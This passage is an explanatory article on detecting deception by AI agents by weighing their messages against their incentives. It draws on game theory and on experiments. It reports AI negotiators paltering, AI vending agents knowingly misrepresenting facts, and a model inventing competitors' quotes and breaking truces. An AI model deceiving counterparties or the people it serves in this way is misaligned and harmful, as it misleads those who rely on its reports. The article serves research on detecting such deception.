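# Detecting AI deception by comparing what an agent says with what its incentives favor

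## What the test compares and what counts as a deceptive message

In an incentive test, the listener judges whether a message is deceptive by estimating what the speaker stands to gain and comparing that with what the speaker says. People do this informally when they discount a car dealer's praise of a car. The same comparison might work on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps. They often do so by exchanging messages with people or with other agents whose owners want something different.

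A company's AI purchasing agent might want to buy a pump from a supplier's AI agent. AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The supplier's agent writes "this is our last unit" and "we will deliver on Friday". The first message is a report, a message about a fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not. The second is a promise, a message about what the sender will do. The purchasing agent cannot check the supplier's stock, and it cannot yet see whether the pump will arrive on Friday. But it knows roughly what the supplier earns on a pump, what a van costs, and how much more a worried buyer pays. The question is whether it can use this knowledge to work out which messages to distrust.

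The terms used here come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The sender is the agent that sends a message, and the receiver is the person or agent that reads it and then acts. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one of them. In a sale, it is roughly money. An incentive is a difference between payoffs. The most important one here is the deception incentive, which is the sender's estimated payoff from deceiving minus its estimated payoff from honesty.

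Cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send, are not binding and cannot be verified. "This is our last unit" is cheap talk if the buyer cannot check the stock. A promise to deliver by Friday stops being cheap talk once a contract penalizes late delivery. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Players may be dishonest in equilibrium, and how much information cheap talk can convey there depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap.

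### Lies, deception and honest error

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes lying, which depends on a message's accepted meaning, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets the message. In the model, the sender observes the true state of the world and sends a message whose accepted meaning is that the state belongs to a particular set. The message is a lie if the sender believes the true state is outside that set. Suppose a supplier's agent believes there are forty pumps in the warehouse and writes "last unit". It is lying even if the buyer doesn't believe the message, and even if, without the agent's knowledge, a fire destroyed thirty-nine of the pumps last night. This definition fits ordinary usage fairly well. Sobel cites an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people to rate eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether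 the speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The speaker's belief that the statement was false had the largest effect on whether people called it a lie.

Deception, for Sobel, is a matter of what the receiver ends up believing. A message m is deceptive if some other message n was available that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. In symbols, writing μ(m) for the receiver's beliefs after m:

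μ(m) = p · μ(n) + (1 − p) · ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state zero probability. Suppose the supplier has forty pumps. If its agent says nothing about stock, the buyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that pumps are plentiful. If the agent says "last unit", the buyer puts that chance at 20 percent. The message is deceptive because the second belief is a weighted average of the first belief, with 40 percent weight, and a false certainty that only one pump remains, with 60 percent weight.

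Under these two definitions, lying and deception don't always coincide. If every supplier says "last unit" and every buyer discounts it, the claim is a lie that deceives no one, which is called puffery. "There is one pump left on this shelf" is true but may well deceive if thirty-nine more stand on the next shelf, which is called paltering. A receiver who ignores messages altogether cannot be deceived by them. Sobel's definition also includes kindly deception, such as a doctor hiding the details of a terminal diagnosis. An incentive test targets only false beliefs that serve the sender's goals.

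AI negotiators seem to palter a good deal, meaning that they mislead with claims that are technically true. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had AI buyers and sellers haggle over household goods while a separate model judged how honest each agent was about its own price limit. The scale ran from 0 for outright lies, through 1 for paltering and 2 for withholding information, up to 4 for full helpfulness. When only one side knew the other's limit, the better-informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 across five models. In one exchange, a seller who would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price", which is hard to classify as a lie. The line between paltering and lying is blurry, though, and a second judge model gave the score for outright lying more often than the first did.

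Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) define belief and intention by behaviour in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, so their definitions do not require a view about an AI's inner life. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knows the claim is true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. It intends an effect if it would have decided differently had the effect already been guaranteed. A sender deceives a target about a claim when the sender intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the claim although it is false, and the sender does not believe the claim.

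Their main example is a small war game with no verbal communication. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows its type. It defends or retreats, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or for leaving a strong one alone. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending and would earn 1 by retreating, so its deception incentive is 1. The opponent does better by not attacking a signaller that defends, since that signaller is strong with probability 0.9.

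When the signaller is weak, this meets all three conditions. The opponent acts as though it faced a strong signaller, which is false. The signaller does not count as believing itself strong, because it would defend either way. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) analyses the same game and gives a test for intention, which is whether the agent would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome it wanted were guaranteed anyway. The weak signaller passes, because it would have retreated had the opponent been certain not to attack. For the supplier's agent, the test is whether it would still have written "last unit" to a buyer who had already agreed to the full price. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not always reveal beliefs and intentions, and a buyer who sees one conversation cannot rerun it to find out.

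The definition also excludes senders who mislead by accident. A tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99 percent accuracy and wrongly calls it in has made an honest mistake, because the umpire believed the call. A submarine that sends the true location of a minefield over a noisy channel may leave its partner with a false belief, but it did not intend to.

Honest mistakes make it harder to use false statements as evidence of lying. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending-machine businesses in a simulation. They classed 12.6 percent as misaligned, a label that covers false factual claims, manipulation, collusion and threats. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims. The simulator's records could settle whether a claim was true,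 but the sender's intent was much harder to establish. Among 131 emails with false claims and available reasoning, the main judge model found none in which the reasoning confirmed an intent to mislead. This is weak evidence that the false claims were honest mistakes, because the judge read only summaries of the reasoning, and the same audit found 69 other emails that looked clean but whose reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation. Many of the false claims could be bookkeeping errors, though some probably are not.

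Promises are also difficult to judge, because a sender can mean a promise and later change its plan. If the supplier's agent has booked the van when it writes "Friday", the message is sincere even if the van breaks down on Thursday or a richer customer appears on Wednesday and takes the pump. Selling to that customer may be bad conduct, but it does not make Monday's message a lie. Li and colleagues found that agents carried out only 31.5 percent of the promised transfers of money or goods in otherwise neutral emails, compared with 56.9 percent in emails classed as misaligned, so a broken promise is a poor marker of bad faith. An incentive test therefore has to be based on what the sender could expect to gain when it sent the message.

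### Why reports and promises need opposite tests

For a promise, the test applies to the promised action. Suppose a supplier promises Friday delivery, which requires an express van at $30, while the ordinary van comes on Tuesday at no extra cost. Suppose also that a late delivery would cost the supplier $10 in lost goodwill. Once the order is in, keeping the promise costs $30 and breaking it costs $10, so keeping it is against the supplier's interest and the buyer has reason to doubt it. If lateness would cost the supplier $50, the same promise becomes believable. Being believed helps the supplier in both cases, since the Friday date wins the order, so that benefit cannot be used to separate sincere promises from insincere ones.

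A report has no later action to examine, so the test considers the effect of the report being believed. Suppose a buyer pays $100 for a pump when it thinks there are plenty and $120 when it thinks it is getting the last one. A supplier with forty pumps gains $20 if the buyer believes "this is our last unit", so that message is suspicious. A supplier that says "We have forty in stock, take your time" gives up the chance of that $20, so its message deserves more trust.

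Claiming to have run out of pumps can be very profitable for a supplier, even though actually running out is bad for it. This is easy to miss if the rule for promises is applied to reports. Someone who made that mistake would ask whether the stated fact is against the sender's interest, find that it is, and believe the message.

Courts apply the same reasoning to reports. American evidence law generally excludes hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert, but makes an exception for statements against the speaker's own interest. A committee report from New Jersey Courts quotes the federal rule's rationale that people do not make statements that damage themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true". This rationale supports the speaker's sincerity more than the statement's accuracy, since the umpire's honest error would still pass.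 In criminal cases, the federal rule also requires corroborating circumstances for a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability.

Both kinds of suspicious message occur in AI commerce. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), an AI seller with a cost of 22.4 received only offers above that cost, so any of them would have given it a gain, but it publicly claimed the opposite. The claim was self-serving because the price would have risen if the buyer had believed it. The seller rejected a final price of 26, which would have given it a gain of 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, and the two made no deal. This is one more reason to estimate incentives beforehand rather than infer them from the result, since a lie with a good expected payoff can still end badly for the liar.

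TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes another vending simulation, run by Andon Labs, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes while bargaining with suppliers. These were false reports that the model could profit from. The model also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Each side can profit from breaking a price truce while the other keeps it, so a promise to keep one deserved suspicion from the start. However, the count of broken truces does not show how many the model never meant to keep.

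### The steps of the test

1. Extract the claim. "The van is loaded, so you will have it on Friday" contains a report and a promise, and each needs its own test. "This is a fair price" may contain nothing definite enough to test.
2. Estimate the payoffs. For a report, compare what the sender gets if the receiver believes the claim with what it gets if the receiver knows the truth. For a promise, compare keeping it with breaking it.
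3. Predict what an honest sender and a deceptive sender would each say in this situation.
4. Compare the actual message with both predictions.
5. Decide whether to flag the message, given what a wrong flag and a missed lie would each cost.

The third and fourth steps matter more than they may appear to, because a buyer who knows that a lie would pay can conclude little without some idea of how many senders lie when it pays. Imagine 1,000 suppliers, of which one in ten is down to its last pump. Let 200 of them be opportunists who write "last unit" every time, because it always raises the price, while the other 800 write it only when it is true, and always then. The buyers receive 200 such messages from opportunists, 180 of them false, and 80 from honest suppliers, so 64 percent of the 280 messages are lies. Now let there be only 20 opportunists. They send 20 messages, 18 of them false, while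 the 980 honest suppliers send 98. The share of lies drops to 15 percent, although the deception incentive is still $20.

Whether to flag a message depends on the stakes. A flag might make the buyer insist on a stock count, which costs $5 in delay and saves $20 when the claim is false. Flagging is then worthwhile if the chance of a lie exceeds 25 percent, so the buyer should flag "last unit" in the first market but not in the second.

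### Counting the errors

Three numbers describe how well such a test does over many messages. The base rate is the share of all messages that are deceptive, precision is the share of flagged messages that are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive messages that the test flags. The table below assumes 1,000 messages, a base rate of 10 percent, and the error rates of the first-stage classifier that Li and colleagues checked against 50 hand-labelled emails. That classifier caught 57.1 percent of the misaligned emails and correctly passed 97.7 percent of the rest. The figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because the classifier looked for misalignment in general and the sample was small.

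| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Honest | 21 | 879 | 900 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Precision is 57 out of 78, or 73 percent, and recall is 57 out of 100. A test that flagged every message would have perfect recall and a precision of 10 percent, equal to the base rate, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without the base rate. If only 1 percent of messages were deceptive, the same error rates would produce about 6 correct flags and 23 false alarms per 1,000 messages, and a buyer who took every flag as proof of a lie would be wrong about four times in five.

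## Working out which messages the incentives make credible

To predict what a deceptive sender would say, a buyer must also consider its own reactions. A supplier's agent that expects the buyer to discount its claims will inflate them further, and the buyer may then discount them more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the outcomes in which neither side gains by adjusting again. In their model, the sender knows a fact, the receiver acts on the sender's message, and their interests only partly overlap.

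### How much a biased report can convey

Suppose a buyer needs a pump but does not know what size the site requires. The supplier's agent has done the calculations and knows. Put the sizes on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the right size s, with every value equally likely beforehand. The agent sends a message, and the buyer orders a pump of size a. The buyer wants a to equal s. The supplier earns more on bigger pumps, but a pump that is much too big comes back as a return, so the supplier's favourite order is s + b. The number b is the sender's bias, and both sides know it. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its favourite order:

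buyer's loss = (a − s)²

supplier's loss = (a − s − b)²

Exact reports of s cannot stay honest here. If b is 0.12 and the buyer takes numbers at face value, an agent that knows s is 0.40 will write "0.52" and get exactly the order it wants. If the buyer learns to subtract 0.12, the agent will write "0.64". The agent's words can still be informative, because, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*, a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the buyer responds only to a few broad messages, even the smallest available exaggeration may be too big to benefit the agent.

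Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval contains s. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected false statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.

The boundaries follow from a short calculation. A buyer who knows only that s lies in a certain interval orders the midpoint, because that minimizes the expected squared miss. Let x, y and z be three neighbouring boundaries, so that the message for the lower interval leads to an order of (x + y)/2 and the message for the upper interval leads to an order of (y + z)/2. An agent whose s is exactly y must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred the upper one, agents with s slightly below y would prefer it too, and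 y could not be the boundary. This agent's favourite order is y + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two orders:

y + b = ½ · [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by 4 gives 4y + 4b = x + 2y + z, and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

So each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The agent always wants to exaggerate upwards, but it doesn't send the next message up because that would lead to an order far above the one it most wants.

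With b = 0.12, each interval is 0.48 longer than the last. Two intervals of length L and L + 0.48 fill the scale when L is 0.26, so the boundary is at 0.26, and the buyer orders 0.13 after "small" and 0.63 after "large". An agent with s = 0.26 would like an order of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both. An agent with s = 0.20 would like 0.32, so it prefers 0.13 to 0.63 and truthfully writes "small". An agent with s = 0.30 would like 0.42. It truthfully writes "large" because 0.63, though more than it wants, is closer than 0.13. No agent gains by sending the wrong message, so the buyer can believe both. Three intervals would not fit on a scale of length 1, since the second and third would take up at least 0.48 + 0.96 = 1.44.

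Even these two crude messages help the buyer a good deal. A buyer who ignored the agent would order 0.5 every time, with an average squared miss of 0.083. A buyer who listens to "small" and "large" reduces that to 0.035. The supplier gains too, since its average loss falls from 0.098 to 0.050. It would fall to 0.014 if the agent could bind itself to give the exact size every time. Sobel notes that this holds more widely in such models, where a sender who has not yet learned the facts would be better off if the receiver were going to know everything. The agent is tempted to exaggerate only once it knows s, and that temptation raises the supplier's average loss.

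A larger bias leaves room for fewer messages. If there are N intervals, the lengths add up to 1 only if the first has length

(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

and this has to be positive. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who use the model to test language models as senders, calculate a maximum of seven intervals at b = 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. At b = 0.25, the lower of two intervals shrinks to nothing. Even an agent with s = 0 would then like an order of 0.25, which is as close to 0.5 as it is to 0, and every other agent strictly prefers the higher order. All of them write "large", and the buyer learns nothing.

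When b is 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. The supplier's advice on size is then worthless in equilibrium, even though the supplier would still much rather sell a pump of roughly the right size than one that is wildly wrong. The exact threshold depends on the uniform scale and the squared losses, so a buyer should not apply the figure 0.25 to a real negotiation. More generally, a biased sender's precise number should be read only as a rough indication. For example, a buyer who knows that b is 0.12 and reads "you need exactly 0.52" has learned, at best, that the required size is large.

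### Promises the sender wants to keep

A speaker who makes a promise must still decide whether to keep it, and making the promise can change what the speaker wants to do. Farrell and Rabin describe two properties that make a promise credible. A promise is self-committing if the speaker wants to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

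In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and their town has three equally good restaurants. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and she will then want to go there too, so the message is self-committing. If she were going to Eatery 3, sending Roberto to Eatery 2 would leave her dining alone, so the message is also self-signaling, and Roberto can safely believe it.

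The prisoner's dilemma is at the other extreme. Farrell and Rabin present it as a joint project in which each partner chooses high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. A promise of high effort has neither property, because Susan earns more from low effort whatever Roberto does, and she wants him to work hard whatever she plans to do.

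*Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, a 1990 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann, concerns a game between these extremes. Farrell and Rabin retell Aumann's example as a stag hunt. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag requires both of them. Either can catch rabbits alone, and does a little better if the other isn't hunting rabbits too. In each cell, Artemis's payoff comes first.

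| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says, "I will hunt stag." If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to believe her, because she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits too. The promise is therefore not self-signaling. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

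Artemis gets 9 from keeping her promise to hunt stag only if Calliope turns up. If Artemis thinks there is an 80 percent chance of that, hunting stag is worth 7.2 to her on average and hunting rabbits is worth 7.8, so she says "stag" but hunts rabbits. She needs to be more than 87.5 percent sure that Calliope will turn up before keeping the promise becomes the better choice.

The supplier that would lose $50 in goodwill by delivering late has a reason to deliver on Friday whatever the buyer thinks of the promise, but Artemis has a reason to hunt stag only as long as she trusts Calliope to trust her. When testing a promise, a listener who finds that keeping it is in the sender's interest should therefore also ask what the sender must expect of others for that to be true.

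### Whether such promises help in practice

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still "do a good deal" to get the hunters to choose the stag. Farrell had earlier suggested that it might matter whether the hunter speaks or chooses first. If Artemis chooses her prey before she speaks, Aumann's objection is compelling, since she will say "stag" whichever she chose. If she says "stag" before choosing, she may reason that Calliope probably believed her and that she had better hunt the stag.

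Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas with students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds for small sums, with partners drawn at random, and in each round one player could send the other a written note stating the sender's intended move. In the version with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, senders promised the cooperative move in 89 of 90 rounds and kept the promise in 79 of those 89. Both players cooperated in 86 percent of rounds, compared with 17 percent without notes. In another treatment, with slightly different payoffs, senders had to fix their move before writing the note. Behaviour then became erratic and was not dramatically different from play without notes, which is consistent with Farrell's suggestion.

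Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of note. Senders promised to cooperate in 79 percent of rounds, but keeping the promise could not benefit them, and about 90 percent of the promises were false. In the other game, where keeping a promise could benefit the sender, about 11 percent were false. The promises looked the same in both games and the players came from the same pool, so the comparison is encouraging for the incentive test.

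Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got results closer to Aumann's view. In their experiments, both players announced a move simultaneously. According to figures that Charness reports, players who had both announced the cooperative move went on to make it only 50 percent of the time in a game with Aumann's structure. They made it 96 percent of the time in a similar game where the safe move paid the same amount whatever the partner did, so a player planning to play safe had nothing to gain from a false promise. Cooperating required about the same confidence in the partner in both games, 87.5 percent in the first and 80 percent in the second, so the added risk probably does not explain much of the gap. The incentive to make false promises seems to have reduced cooperation substantially.

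It isn't clear why agreements held up so much better in Barcelona. One-way notes may create a clearer expectation than simultaneous announcements, where each player wonders how seriously the other took the exchange. Together, the two experiments suggest that a self-committing promise is fairly good evidence for a listener, and better evidence if the sender would gain nothing from making it falsely.

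### A message that fits the incentives may still be true

Reports can also be self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin imagine a company deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding or an undemanding job. She knows whether her ability is high or low, but the company thinks each is equally likely. If she would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, so the company can ask her.

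Now suppose the demanding job is better paid, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. An able Sally will say "my ability is high", and so will a less able one. The statement fits the incentives of both, and hearing it should leave the company's odds where they were:

odds that the claim is true, after the message = odds before × (how often senders send it when it is true ÷ how often they send it when it is false)

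Both rates are 100 percent here, so the ratio is 1. With Farrell and Rabin's numbers, the company then does best to give everyone the undemanding job. The able applicants lose out, even though they told the truth and would have been worth placing in the better job.

A detector that flagged every self-serving claim would flag all of these applicants, half of whom are honest. The company is right not to rely on the statement. But to call a particular statement a lie, it needs something that makes able and unable applicants differ in how often they make the claim, such as some applicants who refuse to lie or a question that able applicants answer differently.

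### Where systematic deception comes from

The pump buyer who hears "large" orders 0.63, the average need of the sites in that group. Those sites need anything from 0.26 to 1, so some buyers get too large a pump and others too small a one, and the errors cancel. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) conclude more generally, in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, that receivers in the Crawford-Sobel model are not deceived on average. They know the sender's bias and allow for it, so the sender's attempt to mislead them fails. A buyer who overpays suppliers year after year must therefore be in a situation that this model leaves out.

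One possibility is a mixture of honest and opportunistic senders, as in the market with 200 opportunists, where 180 of the 280 "last unit" messages were lies. If the buyers know these numbers and, when unsure, pay a price between $100 and $120 in proportion to the chance that the claim is true, they will pay about $107 after reading "last unit". The 180 liars each collect about $7 more than they should, and the 100 truthful suppliers each get about $13 less than their pump is worth to the buyer. Both amounts total about $1,290, so the buyers break even and the liars profit at the expense of the truthful suppliers.

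Many buyers can therefore be deceived even when "no one is deceived on average." Each of the 180 false messages moved a buyer away from the truth, and each is deceptive under Sobel's definition. Sobel also describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which senders who share the receiver's interests make biased senders easier to believe. The market example also shows that a lie earns less when buyers are wary. The deception incentive is $7 here and would be $20 only if the buyer fully believed the claim, so estimating what a sender stands to gain requires estimating how far the receiver will believe the claim.

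Credulous receivers are a second possibility. Kartik and colleagues study a sender who faces a crowd, some of whom take its figures literally while the rest work out what the figures really mean. The sender cares about the average response. In the pump example, suppose a quarter of the buyers are credulous and the supplier wants an average order of s + 0.12. The careful buyers will order s, so the agent writes s + 0.48 to get the credulous buyers to order enough to raise the average. The agent misleads each credulous buyer more when such buyers are rarer. If only a tenth were credulous, it would write s + 1.2.

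Every number the agent writes in this market is false, but careful buyers recover the exact size by subtracting the known inflation. They learn more than they would in the original model, where the agent could convey only "small" or "large". Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, similarly find that when the receiver may be naive, language is inflated, actions are biased and information is more precise. The version with perfect decoding needs a scale with no upper end, since otherwise the agent runs out of larger numbers to write. Kartik and colleagues use that version to defend rules that separate a bank's analysts from its investment bankers, because credulous investors, unlike careful ones, cannot see through the analysts' optimism.

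Receivers may also be wrong about the payoffs. A buyer who wrongly thinks the supplier is paid a flat fee will take "0.52" at face value and order a pump that is 0.12 too large. The error is always in the same direction, and more messages of the same kind will not correct it.

People seem to be more honest and more trusting than equilibrium predicts. In *Deceived while Rational?* (2019), Crawford discusses an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a number and did best by matching the true one, while the sender preferred a choice that exceeded the true number by a bias of 0, 1 or 2. With no bias, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias of 2, messages should have carried no information. Senders did exaggerate, but their messages still tended to rise with the true number,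 and receivers trusted them more than they should have. Messages conveyed less information as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts.

Crawford explains the pattern by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. The reasoning starts with a receiver who believes everything. A sender one step ahead adds b to the truth, and a receiver who expects this subtracts b. A sender who expects that subtraction adds 2b. How much to subtract from a message therefore depends on how many steps its sender has taken, which can't be worked out from the payoffs. A dislike of lying might also account for some of the extra honesty.

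The same explanation covers deception between outright enemies, which cannot happen in equilibrium. If one side's gain is the other's loss, any message that helps the receiver must hurt the sender, so in equilibrium the sender makes its messages useless and the receiver ignores them. Yet in 1944 the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais, and the Germans put too much of their defence there while the Allies landed in Normandy. An incentive test that automatically reversed an opponent's claims would fail whenever the opponent told the truth. Crawford also retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which a general lights campfires on the road where he really is lying in wait. His fleeing opponent takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught.

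### Several meanings for the same payoffs

Knowing everyone's payoffs exactly is not enough to determine what a message means. At b = 0.12, the pump game has one equilibrium in which "small" and "large" are informative, and a babbling equilibrium in which the buyer ignores both words and the agent has no reason to choose them with care. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when interests are perfectly aligned. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd in that case, because people who share a language start from a statement's literal meaning and then assess it with questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?"

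The choice of words is also arbitrary. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and this would work equally well if the company understood the code. Such codes make it hard to count lies. In the pump game, an agent with s above 0.26 might write "your size is somewhere between 0.26 and 1", which is true. Under a different convention, all such agents might write "your size is 1", which is false for almost all of them. The buyer orders 0.63 in both cases and is equally well informed. Sobel shows that any equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel model can be read as honest but vague talk, and that any informative one can also be relabelled so that the sender is lying. In a variant he studied with Kartik, where higher types never send lower messages, every message in the most plausible equilibrium is an exaggeration, but none of them fools anyone.

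A listener needs to know how senders of this kind usually talk, and cannot learn this from their payoffs. If every supplier's agent in a market calls its pumps "industry-leading", the phrase is no evidence of anything. It might be evidence if it came from an agent that had never used it before.

A listener also cannot assume that senders will reveal everything their incentives would allow. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Her payoff is 2 if the company hires her for the right task, 1 if it hires her for the wrong one, and 3 if it hires her as a manager who will choose the task herself. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right task before being hired, but this works only if the company insists on interpreting "I won't tell you" as the name of one of the tasks. In any ordinary conversation, she would keep quiet and get the manager's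 job. A detector that treated her silence as a sign of deception would be wrong, because she stays silent to protect the value of what she knows.

How much a listener can get from comparing a message with the sender's payoffs thus depends heavily on how far the two sides' interests diverge:

| Interests | Example | What messages can convey in equilibrium | What a listener can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
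| Aligned | Susan and Roberto choosing a restaurant | Potentially everything the sender knows | The message is probably sincere. If it turns out to be false, a mistake is likelier than a lie. |
| Partly opposed | The pump supplier with b = 0.12 | Broad categories, which get coarser as the bias grows | The direction of any exaggeration is predictable. The category deserves more trust than the exact figure. |
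| Fully opposed | The fake army before D-Day | Nothing | The payoffs give no reason to believe the message and no reason to believe its opposite. |

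## Estimating what the sender stands to gain

The pump buyer could interpret "large" only because it knew that the supplier's bias was 0.12. Real buyers rarely know the bias in advance. They must estimate the sender's payoffs from contracts, instructions, simulations or past conduct, and a wrong estimate can make an honest message look suspicious.

### The incentive to break a promise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, study games in which every player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one. Their deception incentive is the best payoff a player could get by deviating, if the others act on their announcements, minus its payoff from doing as it announced. Write a for the sender's announced action, x for any other action it could take, and u for its payoff when the others do as they announced:

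deception incentive = (highest u(x) over all x other than a) − u(a)

Shi and colleagues let x include the announced action, so their figure never falls below zero. If x excludes that action, the figure can be negative, which means the sender does better by keeping the promise.

In one of their games, a public goods game, three players start with 5 tokens each and put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. Suppose all three promise to contribute 5. If they all do, the pool of 15 grows to 22.5 and each player gets 7.5. If one of them contributes nothing, the pool of 10 grows to 15 and each player gets 5. The player who broke the promise also keeps its own 5 tokens, so it ends with 10. The deception incentive is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. A player who withholds fewer tokens gains less, because each token withheld saves 1 and reduces the player's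 share of the pool by 0.5.

Now suppose the players will meet again, and a player who breaks a promise loses 3 tokens in later rounds because the others stop cooperating with it. Breaking the promise is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 tokens, and the incentive is 7 − 7.5 = −0.5, so the sender now has a reason to keep its word. An observer who looked only at this round would still flag the promise, because the promise and the rules of the round are the same as before.

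The formula assumes that the other players keep their promises. This doesn't affect the result here, since withholding a token gains half a token whatever the others contribute, but it matters in the Volunteer's Dilemma, another of the games. A player who volunteers gets 0. A player who doesn't gets 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does. Suppose two of three players have promised to volunteer. The formula gives each of them an incentive of 1 to break the promise. But a player who thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that the other will volunteer expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 from breaking it, so keeping it is better. As with Artemis and the stag, the estimate requires the sender's beliefs about the others as well as its payoffs.

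### Where the payoff figures come from

Stated rules and contracts are the most reliable source. If a contract charges the supplier $50 for late delivery, the buyer knows roughly what lateness costs the supplier without guessing at the supplier's motives. But the buyer has to be able to read the terms, and the terms often leave out much of what the supplier cares about. The contract doesn't include a richer customer's offer, just as the rules of the public goods game don't include the 3-token loss of reputation.

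The next best source is the instructions given to an AI agent. An operator often states the agent's goal in plain words, such as "get the highest price you can". But the other side can seldom read these instructions, and models given the same instructions do not all act on them the same way. Shi and colleagues told every model they tested to maximize its final payout, yet in the three-player public goods game GPT-5 broke its promise in 83 percent of cases and Qwen3-30B never did.

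A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward a player can expect from a given position and set of actions. Developers can produce one by self-play: copies of a program play one another many times, and a network learns to predict from each position how well a player will end up. Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy, has such a function. It can supply the figure that the rules leave out. Suppose it values the remaining rounds of the public goods game at 12 tokens for a player who has kept its promise and 9 for one who has broken it. Then

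deception incentive = (10 + 9) − (7.5 + 12) = −0.5

This method needs a simulator with a clear score, which exists for Diplomacy but not for most pump sales. It also assumes that the real players behave like the ones in training. If the copies never learned to punish broken promises, the function would give both futures the same value, and the estimated incentive would go back up to 2.5.

The least reliable source is past behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for a reward function, meaning a rule that assigns payoffs, under which an agent's observed choices would make sense. Many versions assume that the agent usually picks the better option but sometimes errs. For a choice between breaking and keeping a promise, a standard form is

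ln(share broken ÷ share kept) = η × (payoff from breaking − payoff from keeping)

where η measures how sharply the agent responds to payoffs. Suppose a supplier has broken 73 percent of its comparable delivery promises. The left side is then about 1. If η is 0.1 per dollar, breaking a promise gains the supplier $10, and if η is 0.05, it gains $20. The record alone cannot show which is right, because a careless supplier with more at stake behaves just like a careful one with less.

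The method needs a long record of the agent's choices under similar conditions and a correct account of how the agent makes them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that if this account is wrong, the recovered reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's actual reward.

### Why behaviour does not settle what an agent wants

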